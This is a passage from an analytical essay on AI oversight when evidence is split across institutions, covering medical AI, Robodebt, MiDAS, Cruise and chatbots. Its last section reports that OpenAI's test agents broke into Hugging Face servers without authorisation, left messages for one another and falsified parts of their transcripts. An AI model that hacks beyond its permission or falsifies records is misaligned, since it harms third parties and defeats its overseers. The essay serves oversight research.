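ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS is a documented case in favour of bringing records together. Its journalists used a public records request to get the risk scores of defendants in a Florida county, then matched them to criminal records to see who had been charged again. Without that match, they couldn't have shown that the tool wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk almost twice as often as white defendants. ProPublica also published its data, so other researchers could check the calculation. (Black defendants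 weren't a small group in this data, so the case is better evidence for matching than for pooling to increase numbers.)

The Dutch system SyRI shows why pooling records can be dangerous. It combined government records on matters such as work, tax, benefits, housing and debt to identify people who might be committing fraud, and agencies used it in poorer neighbourhoods. People had supplied many of those details for other purposes. A court in The Hague stopped it in February 2020 because the law behind it violated the right to private life. Zaccour and colleagues note that the government had also refused to allow a technical audit. Pooling the records therefore gave officials more power over citizens without giving outsiders a way to check the system.

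SyRI wasn't built for auditing, but a permanent audit file could contain the same kinds of data, and a later government might use it for other purposes. A single breach could also expose each person's ethnic origin, illnesses and debts together. Some people may avoid a hospital if they think it will pass their records to a benefits or immigration office. Besides the harm to them, their illnesses would be missing from the file, so the AI system might look safer than it was.

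Counts alone are enough for some important audits. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights investigated an algorithm that the tax authority used to detect fraud in childcare benefits. The institute had only counts of past decisions for each group and couldn't see individual records or query the model. Its analysis still served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings against the government.

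The risks of a permanent file therefore seem hard to justify for routine checks. An overseer can start with counts from each custodian and ask for a temporary linked file if the counts reveal a problem or can't be calculated without linking records. A secure environment like the one planned for European health data would suit the linked file. The overseer could delete the file afterwards but keep the code and the totals. If another auditor disputed the result, the custodians could rebuild the file, provided they still had the original records.

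## Have evaluators approved unsafe systems on partial records?

Linking records costs money and puts people's privacy at risk, so it matters whether checks without linked records have done real harm. People often claim that evaluators have approved unsafe systems after seeing only part of the evidence. To help test this claim in a particular case, we can ask who approved what, which evidence was missing, who held it, and whether it would have changed the verdict.

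It matters who held the evidence, because sharing records between institutions wouldn't have helped if the evaluator already had it or if nobody had ever collected it.

### Epic's sepsis alert

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages a patient's organs. In 2018 Epic released a model that scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. The company reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites. Hundreds of hospitals decided for themselves to adopt the model, which reached them without clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA regulates only some health-care AI as medical devices, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains.

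Andrew Wong, Erkin Otles and colleagues at the University of Michigan then tested the model on their own hospital's patients. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), they report an AUROC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model raised an alert in 6,971 stays, but only 843 of those involved sepsis, a PPV of 12%. It missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, or 67%. Doctors had been slow to give antibiotics in only 183 of the 843 cases it caught, or about one in 38 of the stays with an alert.

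The Michigan team and Epic disagreed about who had sepsis and when it began. Epic used billing codes to identify patients with sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, objects in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that hospitals and departments bill differently, so the codes are a poor guide to who had sepsis. The Michigan team counted patients who met public-health surveillance criteria, or who had both a diagnosis code and clinical signs of sepsis.

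Epic had also defined the start of sepsis as the moment a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model also used antibiotics as an input. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) lists this input among the possible reasons for the model's poor results elsewhere. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at noon and orders antibiotics. The order raises the patient's score, and an alert appears at 12:15. An evaluation that counts this alert credits the model with finding a case the doctor had already found.

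The Michigan team excluded scores generated after a clinician had intervened. In a later study of 77,000 adults, the model appeared accurate when researchers included predictions made after patients had received tests or treatment for sepsis (University of Michigan, 2024).

Singh accepts that Epic's analysis was correct under its own definition, and the choice of definition can change the figure. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested scores from a newer version of the model against three standard definitions, using data from 198,494 hospital visits. The number of sepsis cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832, and the same scores gave an AUROC of 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94 depending on the definition. But the objection about timing holds under any definition, because staff gain little from an alert that arrives after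 treatment has started.

According to Healthcare Innovation, Epic also replied that the Michigan team had set a low threshold for alerts, which produces more false alarms. That may explain some of the 6,128 false alarms, but not the AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. With a higher threshold, the model would have missed at least as many cases.

Michigan's result wasn't unusual. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combines 11 sets of results for the original model, including Michigan's. The AUROCs ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, all below Epic's range, and the pooled figure was 0.65. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a wider range, from 0.47 to 0.83. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to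 predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

Many hospitals therefore adopted a model that worked much less well for them than its vendor had reported. They had not tested it on their own patients, although they already held the records to do so. A hospital's own system contains the scores, the antibiotic orders and most of the evidence of who developed sepsis during a stay. The Michigan team didn't need data from any other institution, so the case supports local testing but gives little reason to link records.

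The evidence also may not have changed many decisions. All four health systems in the 2026 study by Wong and colleagues used the original model for alerts until they switched to its successor. One of them, Michigan, switched in about November 2024, more than three years after its own researchers published the figure of 0.63. In August 2025 more than 100 health-care organisations were still using the original. Some may have adjusted the threshold or decided that a weak warning was better than none.

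The evidence shows that the model was often ineffective, but "unsafe" may be the wrong word for it. False alarms can make staff slower to respond to real ones, but none of these studies measured whether the alerts led to more or fewer deaths.

### The second version

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. Epic trained it on a clinical definition of sepsis, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. Each analysis ran separately and no patient data moved between sites, much as in federated evaluation.

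The team set a different threshold for each health system, so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases it could score. But it can't give reliable scores in a patient's first hour without a blood count, so the team excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour and had no result yet. The last column of the table counts them as missed:

| Health system | AUROC | Threshold | PPV | Sepsis cases without a usable score | Share of all sepsis cases caught |
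| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% | 42% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% | 51% |
| Emory Healthcare, Atlanta | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% | 54% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% | 48% |

The new version is better than the original, which had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients. The team found no clear sign that the new version favoured any group by age, sex, race or ethnicity. But about three-quarters or more of the patients it flagged didn't have sepsis, and the right threshold varied widely. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of the cases the model could score.

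These AUROCs are not comparable with the 0.63 from 2021, because that study covered only patients admitted to hospital. The new one also includes people who went home from the emergency department, most of whom are easy to rank as low-risk. Dutta and colleagues found that, under the definition used to train the model, AUROC was 0.89 for all visits but 0.75 for patients admitted from the emergency department.

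Other institutions may hold some of the evidence that is still missing. Wong and colleagues counted patients as having sepsis only if clinicians had taken a culture and given antibiotics, so someone who went home with unrecognised sepsis would be counted as not having it. If another hospital admitted that person the next day, someone would have to match the two hospitals' records to find out that the model had missed a case.

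### Three devices out of 1,357

Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, examined all 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They linked 34 of the devices to registered trials. Twelve had results in a peer-reviewed journal, and only three were evaluated on outcomes such as death, serious illness or readmission. Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues (2026), in *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, give a total of 1,451 authorised devices by the end of 2025. Abulibdeh and colleagues removed duplicates, which may explain part of the difference.

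Most of the devices reached the market through a route called 510(k), which requires a device to be "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. The company doesn't need to run a trial. The older device may not have had one either, so a gap in the evidence can pass from one product to the next.

The FDA approved these devices without evidence of their effect on patients. For most of them, probably nobody had that evidence, because nobody had compared patients treated with and without the device. Hospitals and insurers have records of what happened to patients later. Linking those records to a device's output could show how often the device was wrong, but usually not whether patients would have done better without it. The lack of proof of better outcomes wouldn't normally change the FDA's decision, because 510(k) doesn't require it.

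Abulibdeh and colleagues consider the gap dangerous but acknowledge that missing publications don't prove poor oversight, since the FDA also monitors devices in ways that aren't public. Their count may be too low, because companies may have unpublished studies and the team found registered trials through links in the FDA's summary pages, which could easily miss a trial that began after clearance. They also had no comparison group of devices without AI.

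Patient outcomes aren't the right test for every device, either. Radiology accounts for 78% of the total. Software that measures the size of an organ on a scan could be very useful even if no trial of realistic size could detect an effect on death rates. Comparing its measurements with those of experts would be a better test. Outcomes matter much more for software that helps decide which patients a doctor sees first or who goes home.

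Recalls are more direct evidence of problems. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) examined 950 AI devices. According to the American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 60 of them (6%) had a total of 182 recalls. The most common causes were errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and most involved products without clinical validation.

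This is concerning because a trial might have found some of those faults before the devices went on sale. But a recall doesn't mean that anyone was hurt, and companies that run trials may also be more careful in other ways.

Recalls could also understate the danger, since they depend on someone noticing a fault. The American Hospital Association's *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* points out that the FDA's reporting tool has categories only for malfunctions, injuries and deaths. Suppose a device misses one cancer in ten from the day a hospital installs it. Hospitals would have little reason to report it, because it never breaks down and the clinic that eventually finds a missed cancer may not know that AI read the earlier scan.

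The count shows that the FDA authorises many devices without public evidence of how they affect patients, but not how many of those devices are unsafe.

### What Cruise left out

The missing evidence did change the verdict on Cruise, a driverless taxi company owned by General Motors. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car with nobody at the wheel. The car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

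California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had already given Cruise permits for driverless cars when one of them dragged a pedestrian. The DMV met with Cruise the next day and left the permits in place. According to the DMV, Cruise showed it video that ended when the car first stopped, and didn't disclose the dragging. The DMV learned about the dragging from another government agency, obtained the full video on 13 October and suspended the permits on 24 October.

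Cruise said it had shown officials the full video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm the company hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that internet problems had probably kept some officials from seeing it properly. Cruise's staff hadn't mentioned the dragging in the meetings, although more than 100 employees knew about it. The law firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but didn't conclude that the company had set out to deceive them. But in November 2024, Cruise admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation.

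Regulators in the Cruise case were working from partial records, and the case is sometimes cited as an example of this. But Cruise had both the video and the car's data, so the records weren't scattered across institutions. Federated evaluation and secure computation would both have run on whatever Cruise chose to supply. The DMV needed a rule requiring the company to hand over complete recordings, with penalties for leaving anything out. It also helped that a second agency knew more than the DMV did, because concealment can be harder when several institutions hold evidence.

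When records are scattered across institutions, the overseer can get the wrong answer even if every institution is honest. Penalties for lying won't correct the error if a hospital is already truthfully reporting all the readmissions it can see.

### The closest case

Epic's readmission score fits the original claim better than any of these cases. Duke kept using the score while the score's accuracy figures left out readmissions to other hospitals. Insurers would have had records of many of those readmissions, but Duke's published results don't show whether including them would have changed the decision to keep the score.

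The Massachusetts study did make that comparison for other models, and adding Medicare claims made two of them look much less accurate, which could well change a verdict. But the researchers had built those models for the study, and no evaluator had approved them for use. (Robodebt, an automated Australian scheme for recovering welfare payments, comes closer still.)

The claim is therefore plausible, but these medical cases don't prove it. The lack of proof is only weak reassurance. If a hospital approved a bad tool because half the outcomes were recorded elsewhere, the tool would still look acceptable in the hospital's own records. Someone would have to link the records to discover the mistake, and few hospitals do that.

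### Would current monitoring find the missing outcomes?

According to an FDA paper described in RAPS's *FDA seeks input on evaluating AI-enabled medical devices*, retrospective tests and fixed benchmarks don't effectively predict how AI devices behave in real use. Hospitals and regulators have since put more weight on monitoring devices after adoption.

In the federal survey for 2024, 79% of the hospitals that used predictive AI said they evaluated or monitored at least some of their models after adoption (18% didn't know, according to ASTP). Only 58% did so for all or most of their models. These figures are weak evidence of how good the monitoring was, because incomplete checks like Duke's of its readmission score would count.

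*Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* (2025), from the Association of Health Care Journalists, reports that local testing is more common at hospitals that belong to a larger group, have high operating margins or built their own models. The researchers suggest that other hospitals may lack money or technical staff, underestimate the harm or think that testing isn't required. Independent hospitals are also likely to miss more outcomes because, unlike Duke, they have no sister hospitals whose records would show patients' return visits. The hospitals that most need outside records may therefore be the least likely to test their AI tools.

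The monitoring figures also cover only predictive AI. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) report in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, up from 32% a year earlier. The most common use was listening to appointments and writing the notes. If a note leaves out a drug allergy, the harm may occur at another hospital that relies on the note.

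On 3 December 2026, ECRI (2026), a nonprofit that works on patient safety, announced an FDA contract to monitor how AI devices perform in real use. Its head, Marcus Schabacker, had described the work two weeks earlier. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that ECRI was looking for hospitals to help it develop a framework for measuring performance over time. Schabacker gave no timetable or budget and named no hospitals.

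The project's ability to track outcomes at other hospitals will depend on ECRI's design. If each hospital uses only its own records, the project will miss patients' later admissions elsewhere, as a federated test would. Medicare claims would be an obvious way to find those admissions for older patients. The agency that runs Medicare belongs to the same federal department as the FDA, and HIPAA allows disclosure of the claims for authorised oversight. But someone would still have to match the claims to each device's output, which hospitals or vendors hold.

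ECRI also runs a network through which hospitals and clinicians report safety problems, and has extended it to AI. ECRI investigates the reports and shares its findings with the people who sent them. The reports could reveal harms that don't appear in a hospital's accuracy figures, but only if someone suspects that AI played a part, and reports alone can't show an error rate.

Schabacker also asked who in a hospital has the authority to stop using a device, a problem that better records won't solve. Michigan, for example, published strong evidence against the sepsis model but continued to use it for years.

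Britain's medical devices regulator, the MHRA, published the *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) on 10 September 2026. It groups its recommendations under three headings: regulation throughout a product's life, responsibility across the health system, and trust and transparency. The foreword calls for evidence of AI's benefits, safety and "downstream consequences". The recommendations have no legal force until the government or regulators act on them.

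Finding those consequences should be easier in Britain than in the US, because NHS patients have identification numbers that work across hospitals, and cancer registries already collect diagnoses. But regulation throughout a product's life could still rely on monitoring like that in the FAMOS trial, which used no confirmed diagnoses. To do better, regulators will have to decide who matches an AI product's output to later diagnoses and who pays for that work.

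## What happens when the overseer is itself an automated system?

Companies use software to monitor AI agents, and governments use it to check people on benefits by comparing records from separate bodies. The combined records often have gaps, and someone has to decide how the software handles them. In Australia and Michigan, the software filled the gap with an assumption, and the accused person had to disprove it.

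### A year's pay in 26 equal parts

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019. The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits, wanted to find claimants who had earned more than they reported. Claimants reported their earnings every fortnight, because the law based each payment on what the person earned in that fortnight. The tax office had only the total that each employer paid a claimant over a longer period, often a year. The scheme's software divided this total evenly among the fortnights and compared the result with the claimant's reports.

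Suppose someone earns 13,000 dollars in the first half of the year, loses the job and claims benefit in the second half:

| Dollars per fortnight | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actual earnings | 1,000 | 0 |
| Earnings reported to the department | No claim | 0 |
| Earnings assumed by the software | 500 | 500 |

This claimant reported everything correctly but appears to have hidden 500 dollars in each of 13 fortnights, or 6,500 dollars in total. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above 100 dollars a fortnight (an invented rule), the apparent overpayment is 200 dollars a fortnight, so the debt would be 2,600 dollars. Robodebt also added a 10% penalty to many debts.

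The tax office's total is right, but it doesn't show when the person earned the money. Earnings in the second half could be anything from zero to 13,000 dollars, and the average is only one of the possible values. Averaging can also hide under-reporting. A claimant who earned all 13,000 dollars in the second half but reported only 6,500 would match the average exactly, so the software would find no debt.

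If the employer had given exact dates, the software could have put all the money in the first half and found nothing wrong. But employers didn't have to be more precise than the financial year, according to the official inquiry's overview, reproduced in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). Even exact dates wouldn't help with casual workers whose hours vary. Peter Whiteford, who analysed the scheme for the inquiry, notes in The Conversation that averaging works particularly badly for students because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

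### Who had to find the payslips

The department had compared its records with the tax office's for years, but before Robodebt a mismatch led only to a review. Staff examined about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the strongest signs of overpayment. They contacted the claimant and, if that didn't settle the matter, required the employer to provide detailed pay records. Robodebt's first target was 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, which would have taken about 43 years to review at the old rate. The large savings the government expected depended on keeping staff out of the process.

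Under Robodebt, claimants had to go online and explain the mismatch. If they didn't, or if the system rejected the explanation, the software used the average. The department had legal powers to get pay records from employers, but claimants could only ask, and some employers had closed or were unhelpful. The scheme went back about five years, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months.

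Many people never replied, and in the 2015 pilots only about 40% made contact. The department wrote to the address it had on file, and people who had left benefits years earlier had often moved. Others confirmed the annual total, which was correct, without any warning that the software would then average it. By 27 January 2017, the department had used averaging to calculate debts for 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

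The scheme therefore treated a missing reply much like an admission. People who don't reply to a government letter are probably more likely than others to be ill, to have moved or to struggle with online forms, and none of these is evidence of hidden income.

In the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the judge put the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion or more, claimed from about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,100 each. The government had recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Some of these people had been overpaid, so fewer than 433,000 owed nothing, but the exact number can't be calculated from the averages.

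### Why it lasted four years

By January 2017, the press was reporting many cases of people with plainly wrong debts. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates government agencies, examined Robodebt and reported in April that it produced accurate debts based on the available information and that its rules reflected the law. Ministers later cited this report as proof that the scheme was lawful. An independent overseer had approved a harmful system on partial evidence, so this case fits the claim tested in the previous section more closely than any of the medical cases do.

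Some of that evidence was missing because officials hid it. In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which handled benefits policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. When the Ombudsman pressed for earlier advice, officials handed it over but falsely claimed that the scheme had since changed to meet the lawyers' concerns. They also withheld the instructions given to the lawyers, which would have exposed the false claim. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) concludes that one official intentionally misled the Ombudsman and that another misled colleagues who were preparing the proposal for cabinet. The Commission cleared four other people of corrupt conduct.

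So far this resembles the Cruise case, because one party had the records and concealed them. But employers held the evidence on whether the debts were accurate. A debt can be "accurate" on the available information if the software has divided by 26 correctly. To check whether debts were right, an investigator would have needed payroll records for a sample of claimants. A few hundred claimants would probably have been enough to reveal a widespread problem.

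Tribunals also had useful evidence. Some claimants appealed, and tribunal members set aside debts because an average couldn't prove what someone had earned. The department recalculated those debts from other evidence but kept averaging for everyone else. It didn't appeal the decisions, though an appeal might have produced a more prominent ruling, and the tribunal didn't publish its first-level decisions. In 2018, an outside law firm also concluded in draft advice that averaging wasn't permissible, but the department never had the draft finalised. The government stopped relying solely on averages in November 2019, after the Solicitor-General advised that they couldn't establish a debt without further evidence.

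When the Federal Court approved a settlement of about A$112 million over Australia's Robodebt scheme in 2021, the judge saw little evidence that ministers and senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful. A royal commission, a public inquiry with strong powers to obtain evidence, later found much more. Its July 2023 report called Robodebt a "crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

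The case was reopened because of the new evidence. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), a different judge approved a further A$475 million in compensation and wrote that the lack of a legal basis had "certainly" become clear by 2017. About 125,000 registered claimants will share the money, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026).

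### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency went further than Australia's and used software to accuse people of fraud. The software, MiDAS, decided fraud cases automatically from October 2013 to August 2015. In a lawsuit that reached a federal appeals court (Sixth Circuit, 2019), claimants alleged that MiDAS cross-checked records and applied "income-spreading" rules that produced many false accusations. US employers generally report wages to the state quarterly, while claimants report theirs weekly, so spreading the quarterly figure evenly across the weeks can cause the same error as in Australia.

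MiDAS sent suspects a multiple-choice questionnaire that, the claimants alleged, didn't explain why it had flagged them. The Sixth Circuit explained in a later ruling, *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), that failing to return the questionnaire or choosing certain answers led to a finding of fraud. The claimants described immediate loss of benefits, penalties of four times the sum in question, and seizures from wages and tax refunds. MiDAS also checked claims going back six years, so some people had to account for claims from as early as 2007.

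Michigan acknowledged that 93% of its fraud findings against unemployed people were wrong in cases no human had reviewed, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*. About 40,000 people were falsely accused, according to a University of Michigan explainer (2024).

The 93% refers to findings of fraud, not overpayment. In an earlier update on its review, the agency gave "no overpayment" as the reason for only 5% of reversals, and it owed refunds in 13% of the reversed cases (State of Michigan (2017)). Many people whose cases were reversed for other reasons may have been overpaid without trying to deceive anyone. The share of refunds was also low because the agency had often collected nothing towards the penalty.

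The claimants partly won in court. In 2019 the Sixth Circuit let them pursue officials for taking their money without proper notice or a hearing. Michigan's highest court then ruled 4–3 that people could sue the state itself for damages over such violations (Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022)). Three months later the state agreed to a $20 million settlement, which a judge gave final approval in early 2024 (Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants falsely accused*). But in the federal case, two supervisors won in 2023 against the four remaining claimants, who had received more warning before losing any benefits.

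### What machine learning would change

Both schemes did this damage without machine learning. MiDAS used logic trees, which are fixed sequences of if-then rules. The royal commission, quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, described Robodebt as "a system of business rules". The commission also warned that more sophisticated AI could have worse effects, because it works at greater speed and scale and its failures are harder to trace.

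An averaging rule is easy to criticise once someone sees it. Whiteford told ANU Reporter that he had warned about the practice in 2017 but thought then that the department couldn't possibly have done it. A trained model, by contrast, might make a different guess about each person's missing earnings, and nobody could spot the error by reading one line of the rules.

Old findings would also make poor training data. A model trained on MiDAS's results would learn to identify people who don't return questionnaires. It could still look very accurate when tested on other MiDAS results, just as the Allegheny tool could have scored well by learning the child-welfare agency's habits. A fair test would need cases where someone had obtained the pay records, including cases the software hadn't flagged.

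### Would better records have prevented the harm?

They arguably would. In the 13,000-dollar example, a payroll file with the date of each payment would have shown that the claimant owed nothing. The department could have checked the file without involving the claimant, and at much less cost than a manual review. The same check would also have caught the person who hid half their earnings.

Better records would still have left some errors. Robodebt sometimes failed to match two versions of an employer's name and counted the same earnings twice. Pay periods don't always line up with benefit fortnights, so even with payslips someone has to decide how to divide a month's wages. Payroll data also can't show whether a person meant to deceive the agency, which matters for an accusation of fraud.

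The opposing argument is that legal authority and human review mattered more than access to records, and the department's history supports it. The older reviews started from the same tax data, but staff used averages only in limited circumstances, often with the claimant's agreement, and could get the employer's records before claiming a debt. The department stopped getting those records to save money, so lack of access wasn't the main obstacle.

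The law also required the actual fortnightly figures. If officials had followed the 2014 advice, they would have had to drop averaging or ask parliament to change the rules for benefits paid years earlier. The proposal that went to cabinet avoided the question by not mentioning averaging. This suggests that better data alone wouldn't have fixed the scheme, since officials who were willing to ignore legal advice and tribunal rulings could have made another convenient assumption wherever the new data had gaps.

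Human review helps only if the reviewer has to look for the missing record. In 2015 the department ran a manual version of Robodebt, in which staff handled the cases but still relied on the tax office's figure when a claimant didn't respond. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes a similar weakness in the GDPR, which restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an agency can arguably avoid the restriction by adding a minimal human step.

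The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended legal advice on every stage of the data exchange with the tax office and proper documentation of all data-matching programmes. It also called for agencies to publish their business rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them, for a body with power to audit automated decisions, and for a legal duty on departments to help the Ombudsman. The Australian Government accepted all 56 numbered recommendations, at least in principle.

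Carney, in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, argues that the reforms protect individual rights better but do little about the structural causes of schemes like Robodebt. One cause may be financial, since an agency saves staff time by making claimants find the records and collects more money if they fail. A rule that barred agencies from treating a claimant's silence as proof of a debt, and required them to ask the employer before demanding repayment, would remove much of that incentive.

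## How is the evidence divided for chatbots and AI agents?

The agencies in Australia and Michigan at least knew whom they were accusing and could have asked an employer for the missing pay records. A chatbot company may not know a user's real name and usually can't find out what the user did after a conversation. AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions, also leave evidence on the websites and servers they use.

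| Holder | What it usually has | What it usually lacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model developer | The model, its safety tests and the requests that reach its own servers | How other firms' products use the answers; what happened to the user |
| Firm that builds a product on the model | Its own instructions to the model, user accounts and conversation logs | The developer's internal tests; the user's activity elsewhere |
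| User | The conversation and what they did next | The company's internal warnings about the conversation |
| Outside service that an agent uses | A record of what the agent did there | The agent's instructions and often its owner's identity |
| Hospital, police or coroner | The injury or death | Whether a chatbot had any part in it |

If a developer publishes its model for anyone to download, people can run it on their own computers and the developer gets no logs.

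### What one company's monitor can't see

Suppose a man with stomach pain asks one company's chatbot what to do, and it suggests rest. At midnight he asks another company's chatbot how much ibuprofen he can take, without mentioning the pain. Each answer might be reasonable on its own. The next day a hospital treats him for a burst appendix. Each company's monitoring software has access to only one of his questions and to none of the hospital's records, so the first company's log would look the same if he had recovered overnight.

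To combine these records, someone would have to match two chatbot accounts to one patient. Each account might have only an email address, perhaps a different one for each company, while the hospital has his name and birth date. Linking them would therefore be much harder than linking two hospitals' records.

A company can still flag conversations in which a user seems to be in danger and have staff check the replies. But it can't calculate the sensitivity or PPV of those flags, because it doesn't know which users came to harm.

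Short retention periods add to the problem. If a company deletes conversations after 30 days and the man's family complains in the sixth week, the only copy may be on his phone. Inquests and lawsuits can start much later. The EU's AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, but only for high-risk systems, and a general chatbot normally isn't one.

A company could keep flagged conversations for longer than others, and preserve an account's logs as soon as a hospital, coroner or relative reports serious harm. Such a report would still depend on someone suspecting that a chatbot was involved. Keeping every conversation for years would be a poor solution, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages, and the GDPR limits how long companies may keep such data.

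### Evidence from a lawsuit

Goyal and colleagues mention a wave of lawsuits over harm from chatbots. In one of the best-known cases, a 16-year-old Californian, Adam Raine, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents looked through his phone for an explanation and found months of conversations with ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. They sued OpenAI that August, alleging in *Raine v. OpenAI* that its moderation system had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm and that the company neither ended the conversations nor alerted anyone. OpenAI denied responsibility and said in court that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

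Both figures could be correct, and neither shows how far the conversations contributed to his death. But the public would probably not have seen either figure if his parents hadn't been able to open the phone. The company had its conversation logs, the authorities had the cause of death, and no routine process would have combined them.

A lawsuit also concerns one person, so it can't show how many users had similar conversations and weren't harmed, or were harmed without their families finding out why. To estimate a rate, someone would have to match flagged accounts to death records. If the accounts had reliable names and birth dates, a private join could in principle do this and reveal only the number of matches.

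### A break-in with two sets of records

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, discovered in July 2026 that an autonomous AI system had broken into some of its servers. It announced the break-in on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It had not yet determined which model was responsible, according to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that the company had contacted the FBI before anyone identified the source.

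The agents belonged to OpenAI, which had been testing its models' hacking skills. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a security alert on 19 July led to an investigation, and the next day investigators connected the agents to the break-in. OpenAI told Hugging Face and made its involvement public on 21 July. OpenAI took a week to learn of the breach, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

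For several days, Hugging Face had evidence of an attack but didn't know who was behind it, while OpenAI had the agents' transcripts but didn't know about the attack. Hugging Face's announcement probably made it easier to connect the attack to the agents, because it gave OpenAI a known break-in to compare with its own records.

The evidence inside OpenAI was also scattered. One team had noticed some of the agents' unauthorised activity in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't realise its significance. The repairs that month also erased messages the agents had left for one another, which investigators might later have wanted to read.

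### Three investigators, six days

OpenAI then let in outside investigators from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

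The two sides agreed on seven questions. These covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they worked together, and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the test had contributed. OpenAI also chose the period, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the activity in May and a later intrusion into OpenAI's systems.

| | What the investigators had | What they lacked |
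| --- | --- | --- |
| Models | GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran about 5% of the agents involved | The unreleased model that ran about 95% |
| Records | About 1,300 transcripts and over 70,000 messages and files | Direct access to OpenAI's systems; recorded times for individual actions |
| Scope | The seven questions | Whether safeguards worked, how far the breach went, how well OpenAI investigated it |
| Publication | A report in their own words | The right to publish non-public information that OpenAI wanted to remove |

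OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use the main model either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident.

The investigators first worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the break-in. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, including some from the first set. To estimate how much was still missing, they picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent wrote each one. They concluded that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board in the week of the attack.

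This was a good check because it didn't rely on OpenAI's assurance that the transcripts were complete. But the messages also came from OpenAI, so the check couldn't reveal activity missing from both files. METR found some communication elsewhere, which it thinks was a small share of the total. Agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts. The cases METR found were minor and easy to spot, though it can't rule out subtler ones.

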